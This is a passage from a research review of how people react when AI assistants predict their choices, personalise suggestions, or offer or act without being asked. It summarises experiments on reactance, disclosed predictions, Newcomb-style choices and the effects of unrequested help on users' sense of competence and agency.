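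The explanation about customers' own data had its largest effect on bad recommendations. People who wanted Greece and were offered Iceland saw more of themselves in the offer when the site mentioned their data. This helps a travel company but may not help its customers, who might start to doubt their own wishes instead of the site's guess. Weidig and Kuehnl warn that companies could use such explanations to steer people towards worse choices.

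These results differ from the finding that emails full of personal details put people off, perhaps because the Stuttgart explanations mentioned past purchases without listing any, and the imaginary customers already had a relationship with the company. White and colleagues also found that explaining the fit helps. Similarly, *Beyond Standard Defaults*, a paper on environmentally friendly shopping, links giving a reason for a default (an option that a seller selects in advance) to lower reactance. So an assistant can probably say "because you usually go on Fridays" without causing much resistance, but it should be cautious about listing the man's past meals in detail.

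### Can a suggestion be too accurate?

If accuracy helps up to a point and then starts to unsettle people, their reactions should improve and then worsen as accuracy increases. Pengfei Xie, Hongjie Sun and Yan Sun found this pattern for personalisation in three experiments with AI-generated ads for travel, sports drinks and smart speakers. People liked moderately personalised ads best, according to the Advertising Research Foundation's *The Inverted U-Shaped Effect of Personalization on Consumer Attitudes* (2025).

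The researchers explain this as a balance between how useful an ad seems and how threatening it seems. Suppose each personal detail makes people more uneasy about what the company knows, but only the first few make the ad much more relevant. Attitudes will improve until the next detail adds more unease than usefulness, and then get worse. The effect was stronger among people with high privacy concerns, which suggests the threat was mainly to privacy.

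Other research on ads is mixed on whether personalisation becomes less persuasive at very high levels. The Advertising Research Foundation also describes a study of AI-generated faces in ads, in which some resemblance to the viewer helped but too much put people off. The Foundation also summarises a review of 53 experiments, which found that personalised ads were on average more persuasive than other ads because they seemed more relevant. That average could hide a decline at very high levels of personalisation.

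None of this shows an inverted U for accuracy. Personalisation and accuracy can vary independently. An ad can greet someone by name and offer them a drink they hate, and an app can put the right restaurant at the top of a list without any visible personalisation. The experiments that vary accuracy compare only two levels, such as Greece with Dublin and Iceland, or the preferred film with the other one. Both comparisons favour the accurate suggestion, but detecting a rise followed by a fall would require at least three levels.

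Accurate suggestions could plausibly provoke resistance. Weidig and Kuehnl cite earlier work in which highly accurate recommendations provoked reactance in customers who were worried about their privacy. To test whether high accuracy itself provokes reactance, researchers could give people suggestions that are right half the time, three quarters of the time or nearly always. They would have to keep the wording and the personal details shown the same, and measure reactance separately from worry about privacy. They would also have to decide whether to tell people that a program had predicted their choice, since people may dislike being predictable even when nobody is pressuring them.

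## How do people react when told that a machine has predicted them?

Suppose that at four o'clock the assistant shows the man a forecast that he will probably eat at the Vietnamese restaurant tonight, but doesn't book or suggest a table. He can still go anywhere, so any reaction must come from learning that a program foresaw his choice. The few experiments on this have conflicting results. Some people defy a forecast, and others go along with one even when doing so leaves them worse off.

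### Proving the program wrong

In 1975, Hannah, Hannah and Wattie asked whether predicting people's behaviour is enough to provoke reactance. According to *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024), participants took a personality test and then chose repeatedly between two card designs. Partway through, the experimenters said they had predicted the remaining choices and described their accuracy as low, medium or high. Participants who were told the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those who were told it was low.

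The experimenters had made up the accuracy levels, so the result is about how accurate people believe a prediction to be. That is still relevant, because users rarely know how accurate their assistant is. But participants got the same pay whatever they chose, and they gave up at most a slightly nicer card by defying the prediction. Some may simply have enjoyed proving a confident forecast wrong, which is less fun when the forecast is probably wrong anyway.

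Rom Schrift and colleagues ran experiments, summarised by André and colleagues, in which some people believed that a computer program could predict their choices from preferences it had already measured. These people picked options they liked less. Others believed that the program could determine how *consistent* their choices were with those preferences, and they kept to their favourites. The program supposedly had the same information in both cases, so worry about privacy can't easily explain the difference.

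The effect also disappeared when people ranked the options from best to worst instead of choosing one. Hearing that they were predictable changed what people chose, but apparently not what they liked. They seemed to be giving up a favourite to show that the choice was theirs.

The comparison may exaggerate how much people mind being predicted. "Consistent" is often more flattering than "predictable", and someone who wants to look consistent has a reason to stick with a favourite. The evidence is also thin. Schrift and colleagues presented the work in a 2017 talk, and the summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. Three of the people who wrote the summary also worked on the experiments. Nobody seems to have published a replication.

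If the effect is real, it is a problem for people who design assistants. André and colleagues point out that telling people they are predictable could make the predictions less accurate. For example, a man who goes to the pizzeria to prove a forecast wrong gets a worse dinner, and the assistant records a mistake even though it was right about what he wanted.

An assistant might make people feel predictable well before it can predict them accurately. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) describes a study in which 238 people read fictitious predictions about their own behaviour. The participants found those attributed to AI highly believable, although they had seen no evidence that the system worked. People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe predictions based on astrology and personality.

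### A forecast of your generosity

Gorny and colleagues ran the most thorough test of a disclosed prediction, with real money and a real predictive model. They used the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum with a stranger, who has to accept the split. They trained a model on about 15,700 decisions from earlier dictator games. The model used facts such as a person's age, education, income and number of siblings to predict whether the person would give up to a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. It was right about 62 percent of the time in testing, compared with 33 percent for random guesses.

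They expected people to move away from a prediction, and used a small model to explain why. Suppose a person picks an action x, such as how much to give, and values it as follows:

total value = u(x) − αx + v(p)

Here u(x) is the benefit of action x, α is the cost per unit, p is how strongly the person believes that they have free will and aren't merely predictable, and v(p) is the pleasure of believing it. Without a forecast, nothing the person does affects p, so they pick the x with the best balance of benefit and cost. If a forecast names exactly that x, choosing it is evidence of being predictable and lowers p, while choosing a different x raises p. A slightly different x gives up very little net benefit, so choosing it can be worthwhile.

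Here the person is trying to convince themselves that they were free all along, whereas in ordinary reactance they are trying to recover a freedom that someone has threatened. The model implies that they should give either more or less than predicted, but doesn't specify which.

The experiment gave 754 participants from the US and UK 200 points each, worth £2, to divide. Everyone chose how much to give, and a computer later determined who would be a giver and who a receiver. All of them learned that the AI tool existed. Some then received its prediction, for example "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points". Others learned that a human expert had tried the tool and either approved it, so they saw their prediction, or found it unhelpful and withheld the prediction. The experts were three earlier participants who used AI tools at least weekly.

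| What participants experienced | Average share given |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 35.8% |
| Prediction directly from the AI | 31.5% |
| Prediction after the expert approved the tool | 31.7% |
| Prediction withheld by the expert | 29.1% |

People who saw a prediction gave about four percentage points less than people who didn't, a relative drop of more than 10%. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, but it could easily explain the further gap between people whose expert withheld the prediction and people whose expert approved it.

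### Was it reactance?

Gorny and colleagues see reactance as a key mechanism, mainly because of a separate analysis of people who scored high on a questionnaire about how prone they are to it. Among them, those who received a prediction directly from the AI deviated from the predicted range by about 3.6 percentage points more, in the direction of giving less, than those who received none. The prediction had no significant effect on people with lower scores.

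Several things count against reading this as defiance. Across all participants, seeing a prediction did not make people significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range. They gave less, but mostly within the range, so the prediction came true. A defiant person would have wanted to make it false, and could have done so by giving either more or less than the range.

Defiance is an even less convincing explanation for the people whose expert withheld the prediction, because they never saw it. Among those prone to reactance, this group strayed furthest from the prediction, by about 6.5 points more than the group without one. They may have resented the expert for keeping something from them, which could be another kind of reactance. Gorny and colleagues suggest that people were repaying unkindness, but if so, they directed it at a stranger who had nothing to do with the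 decision.

A simpler explanation is that the predicted range may make smaller gifts seem acceptable. Suppose a woman means to give 100 of her 200 points because half seems fair. She then reads that she will give between 51 and 100. A gift of 70 now looks normal for someone like her, so she keeps another 30 points. The results fit this explanation fairly well. Among people whose predictions were correct, those who weren't shown the prediction gave about 94 points on average, and those who received it directly from the AI gave about 83. This comparison is a little unreliable because it groups people by what they did after the treatment. Gorny and colleagues also found no clear difference between the groups in what people thought others would give or what they considered appropriate. But people can treat a range as permission to give less without changing their minds about what is appropriate.

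André and colleagues mention research that suggests another explanation. Weakening people's belief in free will made them less helpful and more aggressive, apparently because they felt less responsible for what they did. Someone who learns that a program can predict how much they will give might feel that the amount isn't up to them, and so feel less bad about giving little. André and colleagues worry that shoppers could excuse an indulgence in the same way. Such people would stop trying because the outcome seems settled, which is almost the opposite of fighting for their freedom.

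The study therefore shows fairly convincingly that a disclosed prediction can change what people do, but it provides much less evidence about why. Gorny and colleagues argue that it may also understate the effect, because the predictions were vague and more than a third of them were wrong. A forecast of exactly 80 points would probably feel more intrusive. On the other hand, participants read that the tool was 85.1 percent better than a random guess, which is true but easy to misread as meaning that it was right 85 percent of the time.

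### Giving up a sure dollar

In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, a person faces two boxes and can take both or only box B. Box A always contains a small sum. Box B contains a large sum if a predictor guessed that the person would take only box B, and nothing if it guessed that they would take both. The predictor guesses before the person chooses, and the person doesn't know what it guessed.

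In 2025 and 2026, researchers staged the problem with 1,305 people recruited online, about 1,000 of whom played for real money. The others read about similar situations. With box A holding $1 and box B either $3 or nothing, the payoffs were:

| | AI predicted only box B | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

The usual argument for taking both boxes is that it pays a dollar more in each column. The AI has already made its prediction, so nothing the person does now can change which column they are in.

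The argument for taking only box B treats the choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If p is the chance that the AI's prediction matches whatever the person chooses, then a person who takes only box B can expect 3p dollars, and one who takes both boxes can expect 1 + 3(1 − p). Taking only box B has the higher expected value when p is above two thirds. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right, but only the argument for taking both boxes fits the ordinary assumption that people can't change the past.

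About 43 percent of the people facing an AI predictor took only box B, giving up a sure dollar. When a random device decided what was in the box, probably just under a fifth did. The odds of giving up the dollar were 3.4 times as high with the AI. Doing so reduced the AI group's total earnings by between 11 and 43 percent. The lower figure assumes that the AI always predicted people would take one box, so those who did got $3 instead of $4. The higher figure assumes that it always predicted they would take both, so those who took only box B got nothing instead of $1.

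In the first experiment, the AI was programmed to put $3 in box B for everybody, so it wasn't predicting anything. In the second, some participants first chatted with an AI that asked about their last expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, then hinted that it knew what they would do. They were no more likely to give up the dollar than people who hadn't chatted. The word "AI" seems to have been enough to influence people's choices, much as in the study of fictitious predictions.

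Most of this looks like self-restraint. Many participants who took only box B gave up a guaranteed dollar because they thought the AI would already have punished them for wanting it. One said they would normally take the safe option but had suppressed their wish for security. A person who resents being predicted might instead take both boxes to show that the choice is theirs, and some participants who took both did say that the decision was personal and had nothing to do with the AI.

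But a few people who took one box said they were trying to outwit the AI, not restraining themselves. They expected it to predict that they would play safe and take both boxes, so they took only one. This was a bad strategy, because if they were right about the prediction, they got nothing. The figure of 43 percent therefore includes some people who were defying the AI.

People also may not have had much faith in the AI. In a later experiment with five rounds, participants initially guessed, on average, that it would match their choice about 58% of the time. That is below the two thirds needed to justify taking one box even on the second argument. Some participants may have been much more confident than the average, but many may just have had a vague sense that it was wise to act as if the AI knew what they would choose.

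When the AI in that experiment predicted two boxes every time, people who took one box kept getting nothing, and the share who took one fell. By the fifth round, that share was still higher than it had been with the random device. The AI's predictions came true increasingly often because people were adapting to an AI that never changed its prediction. An assistant could similarly seem to be getting to know its user because the user is adapting to it.

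In a further experiment, people imagined more everyday situations, such as having applied to two companies. The first company had used an AI to predict whether they would interview elsewhere, and would make an offer only to people the AI predicted would not. The decision was final, but some people still said they would turn down the second interview so as not to jeopardise the first job. Believing that an AI had predicted them led these people to give up a real option. They might not have felt any loss of autonomy, because they would have seen this as their own sensible decision.

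### Being watched while deciding

To predict what people want, an assistant usually has to observe them, sometimes before they have made up their minds. *On My Own* (Zwebner and Schrift, 2020) reports eight experiments on being observed at that stage. In one, students received a dollar that they could keep or spend on small items from ten baskets. A supposed bystander watched them look through the baskets, stood there facing away, or waited by the experimenter, where only the final decision would be visible. Students who were watched while they looked were more likely to buy nothing.

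In another experiment, students could win either a standard university T-shirt or one they designed themselves. Those who learned that a research assistant would watch them work on the design were more likely to settle for the standard shirt. Online shoppers similarly disliked a platform that tracked how they reached a decision more than one that tracked only the decision.

People felt that being watched while they were still forming a preference threatened their autonomy, even if the observer would never learn what they chose. Zwebner and Schrift explain that people feel exposed to outside influence at this stage. Their explanation fits the finding that people minded live observation more than a recording that someone would look at later. Privacy concerns alone would probably not explain that difference, because a recording reveals just as much.

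These experiments involved observation but no prediction, so they provide no evidence about accuracy. But they suggest that it matters when an assistant collects its information. Pulse, which goes through old conversations overnight, should bother people less than a program that tracks them from page to page as they compare hotels. Someone who feels watched in this way may also accept whatever the program has preselected to get the decision over with.

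### Why do some people defy and others comply?

People may have reacted differently largely because they stood to gain different things. Participants choosing between card designs could lose very little by contradicting a prediction. Givers in the dictator game could keep more money by giving less, and they gave less. In the two-box experiment, people stood to gain if the AI expected them to take only one box, and many tried to be someone it would expect to do that. So there may be no single reaction to being predicted, and how people respond depends on whether they would like the prediction to be true.

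Taken together, the studies make it hard to argue that telling people about a prediction is harmless because they can ignore it. They are much weaker evidence that telling people reduces their sense of autonomy, because most of them recorded choices and inferred the feelings behind them, and those inferences can be wrong. Someone who goes to a pizzeria to spite the assistant, which predicted a different restaurant, may enjoy dinner less but feel freer.

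These studies also differ considerably from everyday use of an assistant. Apart from the five-round experiment with the boxes, people mostly made a single decision or a short series of them. They hadn't chosen to have a predictor, and it did nothing useful for them. An assistant's forecast usually comes with a benefit, such as a table at a busy restaurant, and the user can often see what it was based on. The man already knows he goes there on Fridays, so he would probably find it less unsettling to learn that software can predict this than to read a stranger's forecast of how generous he is.

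Composer predictions, the Codex feature that guesses a user's next message, may be the closest everyday equivalent of these experiments. The guess appears while the user is still deciding what to write, which is when Zwebner and Schrift would expect people to mind most. But it can also save typing, and users may see dozens of guesses in an afternoon. A five-round experiment with two boxes can't show whether users stop noticing the guesses after a day or two or gradually start writing what the program predicts.

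## What happens when the assistant offers or acts unasked?

Codex's guess takes effect only if the user accepts it, but the assistant that books the Friday table does so without asking. The booking may bother people more, even if both predictions are equally good.

Researchers have studied unasked help in two main ways, with different results. In some studies, people read about unasked help and said how they would feel about it. On average, they liked it less than help they had asked for. In other studies, people received unasked help from a working system, or from a hidden person pretending to be one. They mostly accepted it, and some preferred it.

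### A message pops up

The largest experiments used vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that readers imagine themselves in. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time US workers to imagine preparing a client presentation. Some read that they opened ChatGPT and asked it for ideas. Others read that a message from ChatGPT popped up while they worked: "Hey, let me help you with this." For two other groups, the helper was a colleague called Taylor, who used nearly the same words.

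Harari and Amir wanted to measure self-threat, a felt harm to one's positive view of oneself. Someone who gets help without asking may conclude that they looked as if they needed it. Participants rated five statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". They also rated how willing they would be to accept the help and how likely they were to use the technology in future:

| Helper | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help | Likelihood of future use |
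|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague, asked | 1.83 | 6.24 | 80 |
| Colleague, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 | 73 |
| ChatGPT, asked | 2.37 | 5.43 | 66 |
| ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 | 57 |

Across both helpers, self-threat averaged 2.76 for unasked help and 2.10 for requested help. Most of that gap comes from the colleague. For ChatGPT alone, the averages were 2.70 and 2.37, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference probably isn't due to chance, but the effect is very small, and whether people had requested the help accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in how threatened they felt.

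People felt more threatened when they asked ChatGPT for help than when they asked Taylor, but unasked help was about equally threatening from either. Harari and Amir suggest that asking Taylor was less threatening because colleagues return favours, which makes it easier to accept one, and people don't have that relationship with ChatGPT.

Harari and Amir argue that self-threat is why people were less willing to accept unasked help. They estimate that each extra point of threat went with a drop of 0.42 points in willingness. For ChatGPT, this implies:

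drop due to threat = 0.33 × 0.42 ≈ 0.14

But willingness fell by 0.52, so threat would explain only about a quarter of that drop, and about a quarter of the drop in future use. These figures are rough because the estimate of 0.42 combines both helpers, but they suggest that people had other reasons to turn ChatGPT down, such as not wanting an interruption. Even the quarter is uncertain, since people who already disliked ChatGPT may have rated it badly on everything.

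### Does it help to ask first?

In their second experiment, Harari and Amir compared an assistant that offers help with one that acts unasked. They asked 571 workers to imagine an AI add-on for PowerPoint. In one version, the user asked it for help. In another, it offered to work on some ideas if the user uploaded the data, and asked, "Would you like me to proceed?" In the third, it said it had taken the liberty of helping and attached a draft presentation.

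| What the assistant did | Self-threat | Willingness to accept help | Likelihood of future use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited to be asked | 2.47 | 5.38 | 59 |
| Offered | 2.93 | 4.88 | 52 |
| Acted | 2.84 | 5.08 | 56 |

Asking permission did not reduce the threat. The assistant that asked was slightly more threatening than the one that acted, though chance could easily explain that difference. The experiment was fairly large, which makes it less likely to have missed a big difference. Its results are compatible with asking being anywhere from about 0.18 points less threatening than acting to 0.36 points more. At best, then, asking first would have removed about half of the extra threat.

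People also said they were less likely to use the assistant in future if it offered help than if it waited to be asked (52 against 59). The smaller drop for the assistant that acted unasked could be due to chance.

This is awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose assistants mostly seek approval before they change anything important. But the scenario favored the assistant that acted, because it had only made a draft, which the user could delete without anyone else seeing it. The assistant that offered had made nothing yet and asked the user to upload some data, so participants were comparing a finished draft with a request for more work. They would probably have cared much more about permission if the assistant had sent the draft to the client.

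The result also makes sense if people mainly felt that the assistant doubted their ability. "Let me help you with this" suggests that someone needs help. Adding "Would you like me to proceed?" lets them decide what happens next, but it doesn't take back that suggestion.

### Feeling incompetent and feeling unfree

People can lose their sense of competence without losing their sense of autonomy, and vice versa. A man whose wife reminds him to take his keys is free to leave them at home, but he may feel that she is treating him like a child. An employee whose boss orders her to do what she does best may feel competent but not free.

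Harari and Amir write that unasked help challenges people's sense of competence and autonomy, but their measure of self-threat is largely about competence, so their results are only indirect evidence about the sense of autonomy. They also argue that self-threat makes even accurate and well-timed help more likely to fail. That may be true, but they didn't vary accuracy, and participants couldn't tell whether the assistant had understood what they wanted because they didn't see the ideas or the draft.

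Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, measured competence even more directly. They asked 92 people to imagine writing code for a new feature with an AI program called CoCreator that could take over the task. Participants then rated three statements about losing confidence in their abilities, such as "CoCreator makes me feel that I do things poorly". Loss of confidence averaged 4.21 on a seven-point scale when CoCreator started the conversation and 3.45 when the user did. Satisfaction with the system was 3.14 when CoCreator started it and 4.23 when the user did.

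The difference in satisfaction is fairly clear. The difference in confidence falls just short of statistical significance in a comparison of the unadjusted averages, but is significant once Diebel and colleagues adjust for participants' age, proneness to worry and other characteristics.

Unasked help lowered confidence more among people who said they knew more about AI. The estimates imply a drop of about 0.8 points for someone with average knowledge, about 1.8 points for someone one standard deviation above average, and roughly zero for someone one standard deviation below. Perhaps people who know AI well take its judgment of them more seriously. Or perhaps people who call themselves the AI expert among their friends are proud of their technical skill and so have more to lose. The study had only 92 participants, so the size of this pattern is very uncertain.

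When CoCreator started the conversation, it told users that it had noticed they were "taking more time than usual to write this code" and that they would not be able to review its code before it went to the team. When users started the conversation, they mentioned their own slowness and chose to skip the review. The unasked version therefore included a criticism and a loss of control, either of which could have upset people regardless of who started the conversation. It was also unrealistic, since few real assistants would introduce themselves this way.

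Other experiments suggest that the threat from unasked help depends on the AI's competence and on the task. In a study of 199 software developers, Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023) found that unasked help caused self-threat only if the AI was more competent than the user (*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*). In a vignette experiment with 135 people, Goutier, Diebel and colleagues (2024) found that unasked help increased self-threat more when the task was important to the user's identity (*Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*).

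These three studies have overlapping authors. Adam also leads a research project on the subject, short-titled "Harmful Help from Information Systems", according to the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's *The Threatening Effects of Help from Agentic Information Systems*. Diebel and colleagues also took some of their questions from Harari's earlier work on human helpers. If scenarios of this type exaggerate how threatening unasked help is, several of the studies probably share the problem.

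If the findings hold, having an assistant reserve the Friday table is unlikely to hurt the man's self-image, because few people define themselves by their ability to book a table or feel stupid when software does it first. A chef might feel differently if an assistant suggested a better sauce.

### When the suggestions are good

An assistant has to be competent to anticipate wishes accurately, which raises the question of whether initiative bothers people more as the assistant improves. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) came closest to testing this in *The New Social Image*. They showed 50 people four videos of a team meeting that included a supposed AI called TAI, a loudspeaker in a decorated flowerpot.

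In some videos, TAI spoke only when the team lead called on it, and in others it spoke up by itself. Its suggestions were either good or poor. When the team discussed vacation plans, for example, the good suggestion was to mark them in a shared calendar, and the poor one was for everyone to email the team lead. Half the participants answered as if they were the team lead. They rated the lead's autonomy, meaning control over decisions and actions, on a five-point scale:

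| | TAI spoke when asked | TAI spoke unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| Good suggestions | 3.71 | 2.44 |

Good suggestions that nobody had asked for reduced the lead's autonomy by more than a point. Good suggestions made on request and poor unrequested ones barely reduced it. Participants who answered as team members gave similar ratings.

This study offers some of the most direct support for the worry that anticipation weakens people's sense of autonomy. People can easily overrule a bad suggestion, and doing so may even make them feel in charge, but a good suggestion leaves them little to do except agree. Participants said that the competent, talkative TAI left the lead with "no room to speak" and seemed to make the decisions.

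But the way the videos were made may explain part of the result. Participants noticed that the lead kept correcting TAI when its suggestions were poor, so they saw someone exercising control, while in the other videos they saw the lead give way. A real team lead could have told TAI to be quiet instead. Participants also noticed the difference in initiative much more clearly when TAI was competent, which would make initiative seem to matter more in those videos.

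TAI also offered better ideas than the lead's, in front of the lead's own team, rather than predicting what the lead wanted. Being outdone like that is embarrassing. An accurate guess about what someone wants for dinner doesn't have that effect, and an assistant that suggests exactly what its user was about to say might even make the user look good. The experiment is therefore better evidence about assistants that outdo their users than about assistants that anticipate what users want.

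### Resisting without feeling less free

Most of these experiments concern work, where people have a reputation to protect. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) instead studied how 305 people responded to different levels of initiative from assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted soft paternalism, which usually means steering people towards what is thought to be good for them while leaving them free to refuse. But they consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own.

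However, people didn't always think that such actions reduced their autonomy. Someone may object to an automatic purchase because it could be the wrong size, because returning it is a nuisance, or because they don't trust the company, all without feeling less free. So if users turn off automatic actions, a company can't conclude that the actions made them feel controlled. Mihale-Wilson draws the more worrying conclusion that people may not always recognise when an assistant oversteps.

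*From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports that 272 people who considered 23 mundane scenarios most often chose to delegate a task only partly. This fits the resistance to full automation, though people who are unsure often pick a middle option whatever the subject. It also suggests that researchers who ask only whether people would delegate a task will miss what many of them want. Someone might happily let an assistant find a restaurant and check for free tables but want to make the booking themselves.

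### Help from something that works

People sometimes respond better to real software than to the assistant in the CoCreator story. For *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a programming assistant that does much the same kind of work. It makes suggestions without being asked and helps put them into the user's code. In a randomised experiment, adding the assistant brought significant benefits, although its usefulness depended on details of the design. But the study was about productivity and user experience, and programmers can get more done while feeling less in charge.

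Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, measured control directly. They gave 28 people a deliberately repetitive social media feed, with about 80 percent of posts on two or three subjects. Half also had a chat window that asked "How can I help you?" and waited. For the other half, the AI described the feed, mentioned posts they seemed to linger on, and offered clickable options, such as more travel or a complete surprise. When someone chose an option, the AI gradually mixed in new posts.

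Perceived control averaged 5.14 out of 7 when the AI opened the conversation and 4.89 when the user had to. The difference was not significant (p = .51), and Xie and Qi conclude that having the AI speak first did not make people feel less in control. But 14 people per group is too few to support that conclusion. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about one. A half-point loss would be roughly half a standard deviation, which is larger than the extra self-threat that Harari and Amir found for AI, and the experiment could easily have missed it.

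The same people did report a clearly greater sense of agency when the AI started the interaction (5.43 versus 4.07). Psychologists usually use "sense of agency" to mean the experience of causing an action and its effects. Xie and Qi measured it more broadly, by asking whether people understood the recommendations, had influence over them and felt that they were actively exploring.

The AI may have raised these scores because it offered clickable options. People with the empty chat window had to think of a request themselves, and only half of them opened it in the first five minutes. Some didn't know what to say, and others hadn't noticed the icon. A fairer test of initiative would give both groups the same options and vary only whether the options appear unprompted. The AI also took little initiative, since it showed a button and waited for the user to tap it before starting its analysis.

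Still, the experiment shows how unasked help can add to what people can do. Someone who is bored but can't say what they would rather see gains little from an assistant that waits for instructions. In interviews before the main experiment, most people preferred an AI that spoke up after several minutes of browsing to one that waited for them or one that commented constantly. One interviewee said constant comments would feel like "someone looking over my shoulder".

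### Thirty interruptions in an afternoon

A small smart-home experiment tested how people react to much more frequent offers. Six people each spent about two and a half hours in a furnished studio flat with what they believed was a proactive voice assistant. Another participant was actually sitting in a control room, watching them through cameras and typing the assistant's words. This method, called a Wizard of Oz experiment, lets researchers study an assistant that understands people as well as another person does.

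The assistant spoke unprompted about 30 times per session. It offered to close the blinds, suggested films and asked about dinner. No one reported feeling annoyed or disturbed. People often refused or ignored its offers, but many still wanted similar offers in future, because they had only meant that they didn't need the help right then. They seemed to find it easy to refuse, since they didn't feel they owed a machine an answer.

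The hidden operators could have switched things on and off without asking, but none did, and their users were glad. One man was playing the guitar over background music when the assistant offered to turn the music down. He later said this was exactly what he wanted, but he wouldn't have wanted it done without his permission, because the right volume depends on the person and the moment. Another user said she would find it annoying to have to turn something back on.

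The guitarist's case is close to a perfect prediction followed by an offer. The assistant guessed what he wanted and he was pleased, but he still cared about being asked. This fits the earlier suggestion that people will pay to keep authority over a decision even when they are happy to avoid the work of making it. But it conflicts with Harari and Amir's finding that permission made little difference, perhaps because they asked about competence and he was talking about control.

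But six people is a very small sample, and they had volunteered to spend an afternoon in a flat that talked to them. Human operators are also good at choosing when to make an offer. People might have reacted much worse to a program that made 30 offers at random times.

### "Who are you to be telling me that?"

People welcome unasked help less when it criticises a choice. Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues (2024), in *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!*, had 30 people order three-course meals from Food Genie, a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. Each person placed three orders. In one, Genie just took the order. In another, it responded to a choice by saying the dish was high in cholesterol and asking whether the person wanted to reconsider. In the third, it waited until the person had chosen all three courses, then said it had feedback and asked whether they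 wanted to hear it.

Dubiel and colleagues call the last version "solicited", but Genie started that exchange too, so the experiment compares offering an opinion with giving one without asking. On an 11-point scale, people rated Genie's behaviour about one point less appropriate when it gave its opinion unasked than when it kept quiet. When it asked permission first, the rating was about 0.7 points lower than when it kept quiet, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The two versions in which Genie gave its opinion did not differ clearly from each other.

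Asking first made little difference to the ratings, as in Harari and Amir's second experiment. But in interviews afterwards, 11 people preferred the version that asked permission, nine saw no difference, and nobody preferred the version that didn't ask. Six called unasked feedback intrusive or impolite. Comparing the versions directly may have made people notice a courtesy that had hardly affected how they felt at the time. Or the questionnaire may have been too crude to detect a difference, since most people rated Genie highly in every version.

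People listened to the menu again and reconsidered their choices more often in both versions where Genie gave unasked feedback than in the version where it gave none. Most found the feedback relevant, and 24 of the 30 saw it as good for their wellbeing. Yet one person's reaction was "Who are you to be telling me that?", and overall 11 found the feedback patronising and eight felt judged.

The study found no link between how prone people were to reactance and their ratings, although 30 participants are too few to rule one out. Everyone placed the order without feedback first, so part of the drop in appropriateness may have come from people growing tired of Genie. Genie also contradicted a choice that someone had just made rather than anticipating a wish, like the magazine that advised students against a granola bar they liked.

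Unlike Harari and Amir's readers, people who had talked to Genie didn't generally prefer a human. Twelve would rather get such feedback from a machine, many because it seemed less judgmental, and four from a person. A waiter who mentions a customer's cholesterol has presumably seen the customer, who may feel judged. Genie may have been less threatening because nobody believed that it thought less of them.

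### Why imagined help may seem worse

People who read a vignette about unasked help don't receive the help. They read that a message pops up, and then a researcher asks whether it makes them doubt their competence, but they never see the slides. By contrast, people browsing a dull feed got new posts within minutes, and programmers got code. If unasked help hurts people's pride a little and saves them a lot of time, a vignette study will capture the first effect and miss most of the second.

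People asked to imagine an offer of help are also usually imagining the first one. A worker who reads about a pop-up doesn't know how often it will appear or whether it is safe to ignore. The people in the smart home learned within an hour that nothing happened when they ignored an offer. A first offer may seem like a comment on the user's ability, but by the twentieth the user can tell that the assistant makes offers to everyone, whatever the task.

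Asking participants about threat may create some of the threat they report. Having to rate "This helper makes me question my competence" makes them consider what the help implies about them, which most people don't do when they see a suggestion while writing. This shouldn't affect the comparison between asked and unasked help if it affects both equally, but unasked help probably has more threatening implications for people to notice.

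On the other hand, studies of working systems may overstate how much people like them. Participants know that the researchers built the system and hope they'll like it. Xie and Qi tested their own prototype, and their email addresses are at Xiaohongshu, the platform whose posts they used. The experiments lasted a few hours at most, so they couldn't show whether people would tire of an assistant they liked at first. Harari and Amir also mention a field study by Liao and colleagues (2016), in which an AI agent's unrequested help at work risked interrupting people and often went unused.

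Vignettes can also make help seem better than it is. People reading about an interruption don't lose their train of thought, as they might during a real one, and an imaginary assistant makes no mistakes unless the researcher writes them in. In these studies, though, the vignettes probably made help seem worse, mainly because the stories were about proving oneself at work and left out most of the benefit. The smart home and dull feed scenarios made it seem better, because people in them had nothing to prove and could easily refuse the help.

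All the working systems left the important decisions to the user. Xie and Qi's AI changed the feed only after the user picked a direction, and Genie commented on the food but never altered an order. People's opinions of assistants that act first are therefore based almost entirely on imagined situations. This includes the guitarist's opinion, since his music was never turned down without asking him.

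They didn't mind 30 offers because ignoring one took no effort, so their relaxed attitude is a poor guide to how they would feel about an assistant that acts unasked. If it books a table for an evening when the man has promised to visit his sister, and he ignores the booking, a restaurant holds an empty table in his name. To prevent that, he has to notice the booking, remember how to cancel it and do so in time. An assistant that acts correctly nine times out of ten might still leave him feeling that he has to keep an eye on it, even on the nine evenings when it is right.

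## Does the result still feel like one's own?

How much of a task an assistant does is largely separate from whether it waits to be asked, offers help or acts on its own. One assistant might find a restaurant's phone number, while another picks the restaurant, the time and the table. Neuroscientists and engineers have run experiments in which a computer takes over more and more of a task. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to measuring how much help is too much.

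Most of these experiments measure the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something. This overlaps with the sense of autonomy, but a woman who gladly lets a friend choose her meal may feel completely free without feeling that the choice was her doing. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes research in which people felt less agency when they ordered others to act than when they acted themselves. So any delegation, including the kind people want, may weaken the sense of agency somewhat.

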